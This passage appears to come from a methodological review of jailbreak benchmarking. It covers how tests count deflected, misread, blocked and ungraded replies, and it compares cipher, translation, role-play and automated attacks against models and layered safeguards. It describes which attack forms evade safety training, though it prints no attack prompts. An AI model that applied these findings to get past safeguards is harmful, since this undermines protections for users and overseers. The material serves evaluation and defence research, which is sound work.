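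They make a similar claim about an automated attack that tries up to seven altered versions of each prompt. The attack raised success rates and lowered deflection, and they interpret this as off-target replies becoming harmful ones. Some of that shift would occur even if the attack had no effect on comprehension. The search stops as soon as the judge labels a reply a success, and if no version works, the recorded label comes from the least altered version. A prompt that drew a deflection on one try and a success on another is therefore counted only as a success.

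### How reliably judges assign the label

An adjustment for incomprehension is only as accurate as the labels it relies on. To check their judge's labels, Ceccatelli and colleagues selected 180 replies, 60 for each label. Two native speakers of English, German and Italian independently labelled all 180, giving 360 comparisons between the judge and a person.

| Judge's label | Person: refusal | Person: deflected | Person: jailbroken |
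|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 106 | 12 | 2 |
| Deflected | 1 | 103 | 16 |
| Jailbroken | 0 | 23 | 97 |

The judge and the person agreed in 306 of the 360 comparisons, or 85%. Of the 54 disagreements, 39 were between "deflected" and "jailbroken", 13 were between "refusal" and "deflected", and only 2 were between "refusal" and "jailbroken". The two human annotators also disagreed mostly between "deflected" and "jailbroken", which accounted for 21 of the 24 replies they labeled differently.

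The success rate over all attempts rises when the judge labels a deflection as a jailbreak, but not when it labels one as a refusal, because deflections and refusals both count as failures. Of the 120 replies in the sample that the judge labeled as jailbroken, people labeled 23 as deflections.

The sample has equal numbers of each label, but most replies in the full test were refusals. Reweighting the table to match the full test gives a rough estimate of how the judge's errors affected the rates. The judge's labels gave an average success rate of 18.4% and an average deflection rate of 5.4%. If its error rates were the same everywhere, people would have found about 16.8% successes and 15.7% deflections. The deflection rate is nearly three times as high because people labeled a tenth of the judge's refusals as deflections, and most replies were refusals.

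The rate without deflected replies barely changes, from 19.4% with the judge's labels to 20.0% with the corrected ones. This is partly luck, because the correction lowers both the number of successes and the number of replies that remain. The estimate is also rough, because the sample covers three of the five languages and includes some prompts with invented words added.

Agreement was lowest, at 76.7%, on prompts that mixed German and Italian. In the full test, prompts that mixed two languages other than English drew the most deflections, 9.3% on average, compared with 2.0% for prompts in one language. Their success rate was also higher, at 20.9% compared with 16.4%. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that incomprehension can't explain this increase, because a model that doesn't understand a request can't give a harmful answer to it. Results on harmless requests support their argument. Mixing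 two languages other than English lowered the rate of correct answers from 70.9% to 55.7%, so the models understood less but still produced more harmful replies.

The labels are less reliable in African languages. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages label 250 replies from five models and took the majority label. The table's first column shows how often GPT-4.1 matched the majority label. The other columns use only the human labels, and the last one is calculated from them.

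| Language | Judge agrees with people | Deflected | Jailbroken, all replies | Jailbroken, deflected left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 9.2% | 29.2% | 32.2% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 9.6% | 47.6% | 52.7% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 22.0% | 41.6% | 53.3% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 38.8% | 34.4% | 56.2% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 51.2% | 22.0% | 45.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 63.2% | 21.6% | 58.7% |

The more deflection people saw in a language, the less often the judge agreed with them. Six languages are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is a problem for correcting for incomprehension automatically, because the label is least reliable where the correction is largest. Other judges did only slightly better. Across all six languages, GPT-4.1 agreed with people 65.1% of the time, Claude Opus 5 68.2% and Gemini 3.5 69.5%.

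Deflection also reverses a comparison under the human labels, which don't rely on an automated judge. Amharic has the lowest success rate of the six languages when every reply counts and the highest when deflected replies are excluded. Each language has the same number of replies, so the weighting problem in the earlier recalculation doesn't arise here.

In 85 of the 1,500 cases, the three native-speaker annotators each chose a different label, and 36 of those cases were in Amharic. Akinode and colleagues left these ties out when they calculated agreement, so the agreement figures omit the replies that were hardest to classify. The published shares for Amharic still cover all 250 replies, so they include some labels without a majority.

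### Attacks that seem to make a model safer

A benchmark without a label for incomprehension can produce the odd result that a model is safer under attack. Maple and colleagues, who tested each model with and without jailbreaks, call the difference the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe share without attack − safe share under attack

Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, so their gap was negative. GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points.

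Incomprehension could produce a negative gap even if the attacks work. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 10% of plain requests. An attack makes 60% of the prompts unintelligible to the model but doubles the unsafe share to 20% on the prompts it still understands. The unsafe share under attack is then 0.4 × 20%, or 8%, and the gap is −2 points. In general, if b is the unsafe share without an attack, p the unsafe share on attack prompts that the model understands, and u the share it doesn't understand, the gap is negative when

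u > 1 − b ÷ p

In this example, the gap is negative as soon as the attack makes more than half of the prompts unintelligible.

Maple and colleagues list failure to interpret the rewritten prompt as one possible explanation for the negative gaps. The models may also have recognised the jailbreak by its form and refused, or the judge may have failed to decode a disguised reply. They say their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. A small gap could also be due to chance. Each model's rate without an attack is based on 264 replies, so a rate of 11% has a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points either way.

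The results by type of attack fit the idea that some models failed to decode the prompts. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for structured output did so 32.8% of the time. Attacks that encode the text, alter its surface or try to override the model's instructions did so only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, little more than the 11.08% for plain requests. Maple and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models below a certain level of ability can't decode an encoded prompt, so they reply harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. The attack works on models above that level unless their safety training covers the encoded form.

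The results by model size fit incomprehension less well as an explanation. All three models with negative gaps are in the benchmark's larger class, and larger models should generally be better at decoding. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the attacks made them much less safe overall. Incomprehension alone is therefore unlikely to explain the negative gaps, but eight models are too few to rule it out. Role-play attacks, which need no decoding, could also account for most of the harm in the smaller models.

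The benchmark's final judgement of a reply is either violating or non-violating, and a reply that misunderstands the prompt counts as non-violating. Adding a third label for misunderstanding to the existing replies would show how often each model misread the prompt. Maple and colleagues instead propose testing separately whether models refuse because of the jailbreak's form or because of the harmful request inside it, which would address another of their explanations.

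## Whether to count only prompts the model understood

Leaving misread prompts out of the success rate makes sense if the tester wants to know how often a model helps with harmful requests that it understands. It is a poor way to compare attacks, because each attack changes which requests the model understands, so each adjusted rate is calculated over a different set of requests.

### The case for leaving misread prompts out

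A model that misreads a harmful request has not declined it, and a more capable model may be able to read the same prompt. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. Nineteen hid the question in a cipher. In transcripts from three of the models, Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Testing those four ciphers on Haiku would give a low success rate because Haiku can't decode them, not because it refuses. A company that relied on that rate could underestimate how vulnerable its model would be after an upgrade.

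Newer models can also be better at languages with little training text. Akinode and colleagues found that deflection in TukaBench's African languages fell from 44.1% for GPT-3.5 to 15.8% for GPT-4o and 7.6% for GPT-5.2.

But success rates fell over the same three models, from 38.1% to 23.5% to 9.3%, because refusals rose from 17.8% to 83.1%. The adjusted rate is therefore a poor forecast of how a model's successor will behave. GPT-3.5's rate is 68.2% when deflected replies are excluded, nearly three times GPT-4o's actual rate. A successor may understand more prompts, but better safety training can also make it refuse more of them.

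Newer models don't always deflect less, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 44.0% of the requests in African languages, though some of those replies were probably evasive, like its deflections in English.

### The case for keeping them in

An attacker who receives a translation of their own request, or word salad, has gained nothing. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built this view into the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores each reply as

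score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero. An incoherent reply also scores zero because it is neither specific nor convincing. Souly and colleagues call such a reply "just as useless as a refusal".

Leaving out misread prompts can also inflate the success rate of an attack that confuses the model. Suppose an attack makes 990 of 1,000 prompts unintelligible and succeeds on 8 of the other 10. Its adjusted rate is 80%, but someone who used it would get a harmful answer 0.8% of the time.

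Jailbreaks that avoid refusals often seem to lower the quality of the answers. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three safety-trained models and on Dolphin, an open model trained without the usual safeguards. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so when a jailbreak lowers its score, the model has become less able to answer. The jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from the safety-trained models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on 171 ordinary exam questions.

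Part of this pattern may come from how the study measured refusal. It used keyword matching, which counts a garbled reply as a non-refusal. An attack that merely confused the models would therefore appear both to avoid refusals and to reduce ability.

### Choosing prompts after the attack

A post-treatment variable is one that is measured after a treatment and that the treatment may have changed. In a jailbreak test, the attack is the treatment, and whether the model understood the prompt is a post-treatment variable. Counting only the prompts the model understood is a mistake called conditioning on this variable. A drug trial would make the same mistake if it compared only the patients who felt well enough to attend the final appointment, because the drugs affect who attends.

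In a hypothetical example, a tester has 100 everyday requests and 100 technical ones. Attack A translates all 200 into a language in which the model understands common words but few technical terms. Attack B puts them in a technical format that suits the technical requests but garbles most of the everyday ones.

| Illustrative figures | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests understood | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
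| Successes on those requests | 40 (50%) | 12 (60%) |
| Technical requests understood | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Successes on those requests | 2 (10%) | 16 (20%) |
| Adjusted rate | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |
| All-attempts rate | 42 of 200 (21%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |

Attack B succeeds more often than attack A on both kinds of request when the model understands them, yet its adjusted rate is 14 points lower. This is because most of the prompts counted for attack A are everyday requests, on which both attacks do well, while most of those counted for attack B are technical. The exclusion rate does not reveal this difference, because it is 50% for both attacks.

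The all-attempts rate also ranks attack A first, which is correct for that measure because someone who sends all 200 requests gets 42 harmful answers with attack A and 28 with attack B. The adjusted rate is meant to show which attack works better on requests the model understands, but it ranks the two attacks in the wrong order.

The tester could correct this by giving the two kinds of request equal weight. Attack A's rate would then be the average of 50% and 10%, or 30%, and attack B's would be 40%. This works only for differences the tester has recorded. If the 20 technical requests the model still understood under attack A are also the simplest, the comparison is still unfair.

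Another option is to keep only the requests that the model understood under both attacks, which is like comparing models only on prompts that passed every filter. In the example, that leaves at most 20 everyday and 20 technical requests. If the success rates stayed the same on these 40, attack A would have 12 successes (30%) and attack B would have 16 (40%). But these rates would cover only a fifth of the original requests.

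The same problem affects comparisons between models. Under a difficult cipher, a weak model might understand only short, simple requests, while a strong one understands nearly every request. Their adjusted rates would then differ partly because they were calculated on different sets of requests.

### Requests translated in part

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried restricting a comparison to requests that the model understood in both versions. They split each harmful request into an opening, such as "Write a script", and the harmful activity that followed, then translated one part into Spanish or Chinese and left the other in English. Across 190 requests, they measured how often a model refused each version.

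In both languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate was 5.3 percentage points higher when the opening was translated than when the harmful activity was translated. This may be because Gemini sometimes failed to understand the translated activity and so didn't detect the harm.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues separately asked Gemini what each prompt was requesting, and a judge model checked its answers. Gemini recovered both parts of the request for 1,895 of 2,693 prompts, or 70.4%. The researchers then recalculated the gap using only requests that Gemini had recovered correctly from both versions being compared.

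| Gap in refusal rates, with 95% interval | All requests | Requests recovered from both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.3 points (1.6 to 9.1), 188 requests | 4.6 points (0.8 to 9.0), 130 requests |
| Chinese | 5.3 points (1.1 to 9.5), 187 requests | 6.0 points (1.6 to 10.9), 133 requests |

The restriction lowered the Spanish estimate and raised the Chinese one, by less than a point each. If misreading had caused the whole gap, it should have disappeared. Among the requests that the restriction removed, the gap was about 6.9 points in Spanish and 3.7 in Chinese, calculated by subtracting the published counts. These figures are very uncertain because Gemini's results differed between the two versions on only six of the removed requests in each language. The original gaps were not firmly established either, since neither was significant after the study's correction for multiple tests.

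Zhou and colleagues treat the restricted estimates as a sensitivity check and "never the primary" analysis. Translation affects comprehension, so restricting the estimates this way conditions on a post-treatment variable and describes a different population of requests. Requiring Gemini to understand both versions avoids the mismatch between attacks A and B, because each comparison uses the same requests on both sides. But the Spanish and Chinese results still cover different requests, and only 109 requests passed in all four versions.

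The check can make a large difference. In an earlier pilot, the same kind of restriction roughly halved one estimated effect on harmful answers, from 7.2 points to 3.8.

The recovery test may also have overstated how often Gemini failed to understand. Spanish and Chinese have plenty of training text, so a failure rate of almost 30% seems high for misreading alone. Some failures may have been refusals to repeat a harmful request, or correct answers that an overly strict judge marked wrong. If Gemini wouldn't restate the most harmful requests, counting only the prompts it appeared to understand would have excluded the ones it was most likely to refuse in the main test.

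### Exclusions fixed before the attack

A tester can avoid this problem by using the model's behaviour without an attack to decide which prompts to exclude. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* for a different kind of attack. It targets systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and it succeeds if the system stops answering a harmless question. These systems fail to answer some questions even without an attack, so Li and colleagues excluded those before calculating the success rate.

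| Question set | Success rate, all questions | Success rate, already unanswered questions dropped |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 87.0% | 76.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 76.5% | 68.5% |
| HotpotQA | 98.5% | 94.5% |

Here the exclusion lowers the success rate, because a question that the system never answers would otherwise count as a success even though the attack did not cause it. Leaving out misread jailbreaks raises the rate. If all the dropped questions also went unanswered under attack, the figures imply that the rule removed roughly 45% of the questions in NQ, 25% in MS-MARCO and 70% in HotpotQA.

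Those exclusions are large, but the attack did not influence them. Every attack on the same system is scored on the same questions, so the rates are comparable. Comparisons between systems could still be uneven, because each system may fail on different questions without an attack.

A jailbreak tester could similarly drop goals that the model already answers without a jailbreak, or goals that it misunderstands in plain English. Both rules are safe for comparing attacks on one model, but they don't cover prompts that the model misreads because the attack disguises them, which are usually the ones in dispute.

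Testers can also screen prompts after rewriting them but before sending them to the model under test. Zhou and colleagues had a judge model check whether each partly translated prompt kept its original meaning. The judge rejected between 17 and 31 of the 245 harmful requests, depending on which parts were in which language. Zhou and colleagues removed a request from all nine versions if it failed in any of them, so the comparisons all used the same requests.

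This kind of screening can still change what a study covers. Of the 300 harmful requests in the original sample, 190 remained after all the checks. None of the 45 copyright requests remained, and only 3 of the 20 about chemical and biological harms did. The results are comparable across translations but provide almost no evidence about those two subjects.

### Ways to test comprehension

A reply to a harmful prompt is weak evidence of whether the model understood it, so testers need a separate measure.

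| Test | What the tester does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the request | Asks the model to restate the disguised request | The model may refuse, or may restate a request that it can't answer well |
| Matched harmless prompts | Sends similar but harmless requests in the same disguise | Gives an average, not a result for each harmful prompt |
| Ordinary questions | Sends questions with known answers in the same disguise | Mixes misreading with poorer reasoning |

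Of the three, only the recovery test gives a result for each harmful prompt, which lets a tester exclude individual prompts. But it tells the model to work out what the prompt means, which a jailbreak may not do, so the model could pass the test and still misread the same prompt during the attack. Understanding a disguised request also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned poorly when they had to write in it.

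Matched harmless prompts give the model less reason to refuse or evade. TukaBench, for example, pairs a request for a guide to cheating in online exams with a question about how to get an edge in them. An off-target reply to the harmless version suggests that the model didn't understand it. Models sometimes give off-target replies to plain English too, so the tester also needs to run the same prompts without the disguise. The increase in off-target replies under the disguise measures incomprehension better than the rate under the disguise alone.

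Ordinary questions have an answer key, so scoring them requires no judgement about harm. The drop in a model's score when the questions are disguised shows how much the disguise reduces the model's ability to answer them, but not whether the model misread a question or understood it and reasoned badly. A tester could use the drop to decide whether incomprehension is likely to matter for a given attack and model, but not which harmful prompts to exclude.

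Souly and colleagues avoided the problem of refusal, while keeping the original requests, by giving the harmful prompts to Dolphin, a model that doesn't refuse. But their result applies to Dolphin, which may fail to read a cipher that the model under test can read easily.

### How much ability an attack costs

In the first version of their paper, Souly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 168 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. It answered 78% correctly without a jailbreak. It scored below 50% when they translated the questions into Zulu or Hmong, and 35% with a simple letter-substitution cipher. The questions were harmless, so refusals probably don't explain the lower scores.

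Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance with the cipher. If it guessed at random on every question it couldn't solve, it solved about 71% of the questions without the cipher and about 13% with it.

These scores count only replies that contained a valid answer. With the cipher, fewer than 10% of replies had no valid answer, so counting them as wrong would lower the 35% to about 31% at the lowest. The choice would have mattered more in another version of the experiment, which gave no instructions on how to format the answer and in which one combination of jailbreaks left more than 60% of replies without a valid answer. In a score based on the remaining replies, the attack would again have affected which replies were counted.

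Misreading a question can look like a lack of knowledge. One physics question asked what a step-up transformer can step up, and the correct answer, voltage, was option A. When GPT-4 decoded the question, it listed voltage as option B and then answered B. It was marked wrong even though it apparently knew the physics.

Stronger models lose much less ability. On the five sets of biology questions that Zhu and colleagues used, jailbroken Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6, with its thinking effort at maximum, lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all questions, so a reply without a usable answer lowered the score. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and used the best result for each jailbreak, to estimate what a persistent attacker could get.

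Some of the improvement may come from the extra thinking rather than the stronger model. The study also covers only one company's models and assumes that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful requests.

The loss remains on some tasks. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that relied mainly on recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 built not to refuse lost an average of 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks.

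The loss also depends on the attack. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy under one automated attack that leaves the question unchanged. Leaving out misread prompts would probably change that attack's success rate on Opus very little, but it could greatly raise the rate for a complex cipher on Haiku. A tester therefore can't measure incomprehension once and apply the same correction to every model and attack.

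## Missing outputs and judge failures

The tester knows that the attacker got nothing if a provider blocks a prompt or a model misreads it, but doesn't know whether the jailbreak worked if the reply never arrives or the judge fails to label it. The tester can then count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, but each choice is a different guess about the unknown result.

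### Lost replies and unlabelled replies

Judge failures are much easier to repair than missing outputs, because the tester still has the reply and can give it to another judge or a person, even months later. A lost reply can't be recovered, and sending the prompt again may produce a different one.

Retrying lost attempts helps only when the loss had nothing to do with what the model was writing. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 40% of attempts and refuses otherwise. The harmful answers are long, so 30% time out, while the short refusals always arrive. Of 100 attempts, 12 harmful answers are lost, and the tester sees 28 successes in 88 replies, or 31.8%. If the tester retries every lost attempt until a reply arrives, the expected rate is still 31.8%, because the retries time out in the same way. A longer time limit would fix the problem.

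When a reply hits a length limit, the judge can still score any text that arrived, but the most harmful details may have come after the cutoff. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the first 512 tokens of every reply, a limit taken from the earlier benchmark HarmBench. The limit is the same for all attacks, but it could still lower the score of an attack whose answers begin with a long preamble.

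### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what caused the loss. In the simplest case, called "missing completely at random", the loss is unrelated to anything about the attempt. An example is a network fault that loses one call in fifty, regardless of the prompt or reply. Excluding those attempts makes the estimated success rate less precise but doesn't bias it.

In the second case, facts that the tester has recorded explain the loss. Suppose a tester runs attack A 500 times and then attack B 500 times, but a daily quota cuts off the last 300 attempts. Attack A works 40% of the time and attack B 10%, so the full test would have a success rate of 25%. The 700 completed attempts include 200 successes from A and 20 from B, which gives a pooled rate of 31.4%. The tester knows from the log which attack each lost attempt belonged to, and can recover the 25% by calculating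 each attack's rate separately and averaging the two. This works only if the 200 completed attempts with attack B are typical of all 500. They may not be if the tester ran the goals subject by subject, because the quota may then have removed whole subjects.

This second case is confusingly called "missing at random". Quotas can remove a lot of data this way. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a language model's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its next one, using yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. Daily quotas limited two Gemini models to 1,470 and 990 calls, compared with 8,190 for most of the other models.

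In the third case, "missing not at random", whether a result is missing depends on the result itself, even after the tester has allowed for everything in the log. This can happen when a judge refuses to read harmful text. Suppose 250 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the judge refuses to grade 50 of them and 15 of the harmless ones. The tester gets 21.4% by dropping the ungraded replies (200 of 935) and 20.0% by counting them as failed jailbreaks. Both are below the true 25.0%, and the tester could not detect the error from the log.

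A short formula shows when dropping is harmless. Let m be the share of attempts with missing results, p the success rate among the attempts with known results, and q the success rate among the missing ones. The true rate is (1 − m) × p + m × q, so

rate after dropping − true rate = m × (p − q)

The error is small if few results are missing, or if the missing attempts succeeded about as often as the others. If 5% of results are missing and the two success rates differ by 40 percentage points, the error is 2 percentage points. The tester knows how many results are missing and how often the other attempts succeeded, but can learn the success rate of the missing attempts only by recovering some of their results.

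### A judge that refused to grade successes

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did recover them in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna, separately and together, on the 100 goals of JBB-Behaviors, and repeated the main tests three times. Their strongest attack, an automated search that evolves fluent prompts, succeeded on 74% of attempts without safeguards.

The judge, a language model using the StrongREJECT rubric, refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies (3.0%), but 197 of these replies came from the strongest attack. Those 197 were about 9% of that attack's attempts, excluding tests of one safeguard that blocked nearly everything. None of the 240 judge failures was a formatting error, and none of the ungraded replies was a refusal by Vicuna. The ungraded replies were about as long as the graded ones, with medians of 1,058 and 1,095 characters.

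Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all 240 replies to a second judge, a reasoning model from a different developer. It graded every reply and labelled 167 as successful jailbreaks. Under the strongest attack, 152 of the 197 were successes (77%), compared with 15 of the other 43 (35%).

Counting the first judge's refusals as failed jailbreaks would have lowered the strongest attack's success rate by 7 to 9 points for each safeguard except the one that blocked nearly everything. Jordan's rule, described earlier, counts missing verdicts this way. It was harmless in Jordan's experiment, where almost no verdicts were missing, but it would have caused a large error here.

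Dropping the ungraded replies would have worked much better than counting them as failures. For the strongest attack, again without the safeguard that blocked nearly everything, the pooled published rates give a success rate of about 65% if the ungraded replies count as failures, 72% if they are dropped and 73% with the second judge's labels. The ungraded replies succeeded only slightly more often than the graded ones, so p and q were close.

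They were close because this attack usually worked. If a weaker attack had succeeded on 20% of its graded replies but still on 77% of its ungraded ones, leaving out the same share of replies would understate its success rate by more than 5 points.

The second judge could also be wrong. One author labelled the 197 replies without seeing any judge's verdict and agreed with the second judge on 151 of them (77%). The same author agreed with the first judge on 79% of a sample of 80 replies that it had graded the same way five times in a row, so the recovered labels seem about as reliable as the ordinary ones. Even if all 46 disagreements went in the same direction, the pooled success rate would move by only about 2 percentage points. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from a single annotator who, as an author, is not independent.

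The judge also refused to grade some replies in the rest of the study. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard on prompts designed to beat the others, the judge refused to grade 490 of 6,400 replies, and the second judge labelled 360 of those as successes. When they attacked several safeguards at once, the judge refused to grade 118 of 2,646 replies, of which 88 were successes. Excluding the 43 replies to weaker attacks, roughly three-quarters or more of the ungraded replies in all three sets of results were real jailbreaks.

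The missing labels mattered less for the study's main question of whether different safeguards fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the correlation between pairs of safeguards with the correlation between repeated runs of the attack without any safeguard. Counting the judge's refusals as failures raised that baseline from 0.620 to 0.685 and cut the number of pairs above it from five to two. No pair was clearly above the baseline with either counting method.

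### Choosing another judge or filling the gaps

Huang and colleagues dealt with judge refusals mainly by choosing judges that rarely refuse. GuidedBench has 200 harmful questions, each with a checklist of the details a useful answer would contain, and a reply's score is the share of those details the judge finds. They tried four judge models. GPT-4o refused 2.44% of the grading tasks and GPT-4o-mini refused 5.5%, while DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-v1.5-pro refused none.

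They had set a limit of 5% and discarded GPT-4o-mini for exceeding it. They kept GPT-4o and counted every reply it failed to grade as a complete success, with the top score. This can raise GPT-4o's average score by at most 2.44 points. The published scores come from DeepSeek-V3, so the filled-in scores don't affect them.

Choosing the judge that didn't refuse doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. Two experts labelled 700 replies, and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with them 97.1% and 94.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% and 88.5% for GPT-4o. The three remaining judges also gave similar scores, differing by less than 1.56% on average.

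A fixed limit of 5% is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the size of the measured rates. In GuidedBench, the attack that translates questions into other languages had an average score of 2.63%. An error of 2.44 points would nearly double that score, but would hardly matter for the attack that scored 29.45%. The maximum error of 2.44 points also applies only to the average over all grading tasks. If every refusal fell on one attack that accounted for a tenth of the tasks, filling in the missing grades could raise that attack's score by as much as 24.4 points.

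Replacing missing scores with the maximum is cautious when the aim is to avoid underestimating danger. But it favors anyone promoting a new attack, since every reply the judge doesn't score improves the attack's result.

### Worst-case bounds

A tester who can't recover the missing results can still calculate how far they could move the rate, in the same way as for blocked attempts. Let the true rate be the one that the test would have given if every reply had arrived and received a label. It is lowest if none of the missing attempts succeeded and highest if all of them did, so

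S ÷ N ≤ true rate ≤ (S + M + J) ÷ N

The width of this range is (M + J) ÷ N, the share of attempts with missing results. The bounds hold regardless of why the results are missing, but they are often wide.

In an invented example, Model A has 120 successes and 50 missing outputs in 1,000 attempts, so its true success rate is between 12.0% and 17.0%. Model B has 150 successes and 50 missing outputs in 1,000 attempts, so its true rate is between 15.0% and 20.0%. If missing outputs count as failures, Model B's rate is 3 points higher, but its true lead could be anywhere from −2 to 8 points. The order is certain only if the lead is larger than the trailing model's share of missing outputs, so Model A would need fewer than 30 missing outputs here.

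These ranges count provider-side blocks as failed jailbreaks, which is correct when evaluating a service. When evaluating the model alone, the outcomes of Model A's 300 blocked attempts are also unknown, so the upper bound rises to 47.0%.

More attempts reduce sampling error, but they don't narrow the bounds if the same share of replies goes missing. Adding 95% sampling margins at both ends widens Model A's range from 12.0–17.0% to about 10.0–19.3%. With ten times as many attempts, each margin would shrink to less than a point, but the 5-point gap caused by missing outputs would remain.

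Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 76.02% in *Paper2Skill*, counting unjudged evaluations as failures. If all those evaluations had succeeded, the rate would be 86.17%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed published both bounds for each safeguard and the rate after the second judge filled the gaps. The table shows five of the eight rows for their strongest attack, with 300 attempts in each. The likelihood filter blocks improbable-looking text, and the token-anomaly check looks for unusual tokens. The perturbation method runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The guard model is a separate safety classifier.

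| Safeguard | Judge refusals | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Second judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 66% | 75% | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | 30 | 65% | 75% | 72% |
| Token-anomaly check | 33 | 66% | 77% | 74% |
| Perturbation method | 25 | 58% | 67% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The guard model clearly works, whatever the missing labels would have been. The bounds don't show whether the perturbation method works, because the highest possible jailbreak success rate with it, 67%, is just above the lowest possible rate without a safeguard, 66%. The second judge's labels show that it does, because 43 of the matched attempts succeeded only without the method and 15 only with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

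Rates per goal can have much wider bounds than rates per attempt. Suppose a tester tries 100 goals ten times each, 5% of the replies go missing at random, and 30 goals have at least one success. The missing replies can't change the result for those 30. Each goal has a 40% chance of losing at least one of its ten replies, so about 28 of the other 70 goals have a missing reply that might have been a success. The bounds on the rate per goal therefore run from 30% to about 58%, while the bounds on the rate per attempt are only 5 percentage points apart.

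### When the missing share is larger than the effect

Worst-case bounds are most likely to leave a result inconclusive when the measured difference is small. Temkit collected 84,088 yes-or-no judgments and excluded 5,965 (7.09%) because the program could not find a clear "yes" or "no" in them. Earlier verdicts shifted judgments by an average of about 5 percentage points, which is smaller than the share of judgments that were missing. Dividing the average shift by the spread of the shifts gives a standardised effect of −0.17.

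To bound the effect, Temkit labeled every unreadable answer in the way that would shrink the effect most, and then in the way that would enlarge it most. Each time, unreadable answers on the two sides of a comparison got opposite labels. The effect was −0.025 with the first labeling and −0.32 with the second, so it stayed negative, but its size could vary by a factor of about 13.

Temkit considers both extremes implausible, because all the unreadable answers would have to push the result the same way. That seems reasonable, but the answers were not missing completely at random. The program failed on 9.7% of the judgments made in a fresh conversation and on 6.3% to 7.4% of those made after earlier verdicts. By model, the share ranged from 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 28.4% for Qwen3 30B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 22.3%. The effect stayed at −0.17 without Claude Opus 4.6, which is reassuring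 about that model but not about Qwen3 30B, the largest source of missing answers.

Many of the unreadable answers began with phrases such as "This depends on". In a jailbreak test, a judge would probably hedge like this on borderline replies that contain a little harmful content. Dropping these verdicts would remove the cases where the definition of success matters most. A tester can reduce the problem by telling the judge to choose from a few fixed labels, including one for partial help.

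Bounds on missing labels also don't cover wrong ones. Temkit's first program for reading the answers recognised "no" more readily than "yes". A version that treated the two equally changed 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes", none of which had been missing, and moved the effect from −0.14 to −0.17 on the data available at the time. In the safeguards study, the author relabelled 584 replies to the strongest attack and changed 213 of the existing labels, more than the 197 that the first judge had left blank.

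Resuming a crashed run can produce duplicate results. When a full disk stopped the run with Qwen3 30B, Temkit accidentally started two copies of the program that resumed it, which produced 2,186 duplicates. Keeping the first result for each condition gave an effect of 0.10 for that model, and keeping the last gave 0.22. Only the larger effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Counting both copies would also inflate N.

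### Losing whole attacks, models and languages

Sometimes a technical problem removes a whole attack or model instead of scattered attempts. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks for the MLCommons benchmark but excluded one after finding a limitation in their automated judge. They therefore published no result for that attack's category, which covers deceptive framing of the request.

The other eleven attacks drew unsafe replies 18.65% of the time. If the twelfth had the same weight as each of the others, the same kind of bounds would put the rate over all twelve between 17.1%, if it never worked, and 25.4%, if it always did. Leaving it out is therefore more likely to have hidden a higher overall rate than a much lower one, though the attack would have had to work more than 18.65% of the time to raise the rate at all.

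The benchmark also lost two of its ten systems when the company hosting the models changed its service shortly after Maple and colleagues chose them. They had aimed for five systems of up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones, but ended up with three of the smaller systems and five of the larger. If the original ten were evenly split, both lost systems were from the smaller group.

That would matter because the three remaining small systems have an average gap of about 21 points, far above the published average of 7.57 points for all eight systems, which implies an average change close to zero for the larger ones. Two more small systems with similar gaps would have raised the overall average to about 10 points. Each system's size is recorded, so a reader can allow for the loss by looking at the small and larger systems separately.

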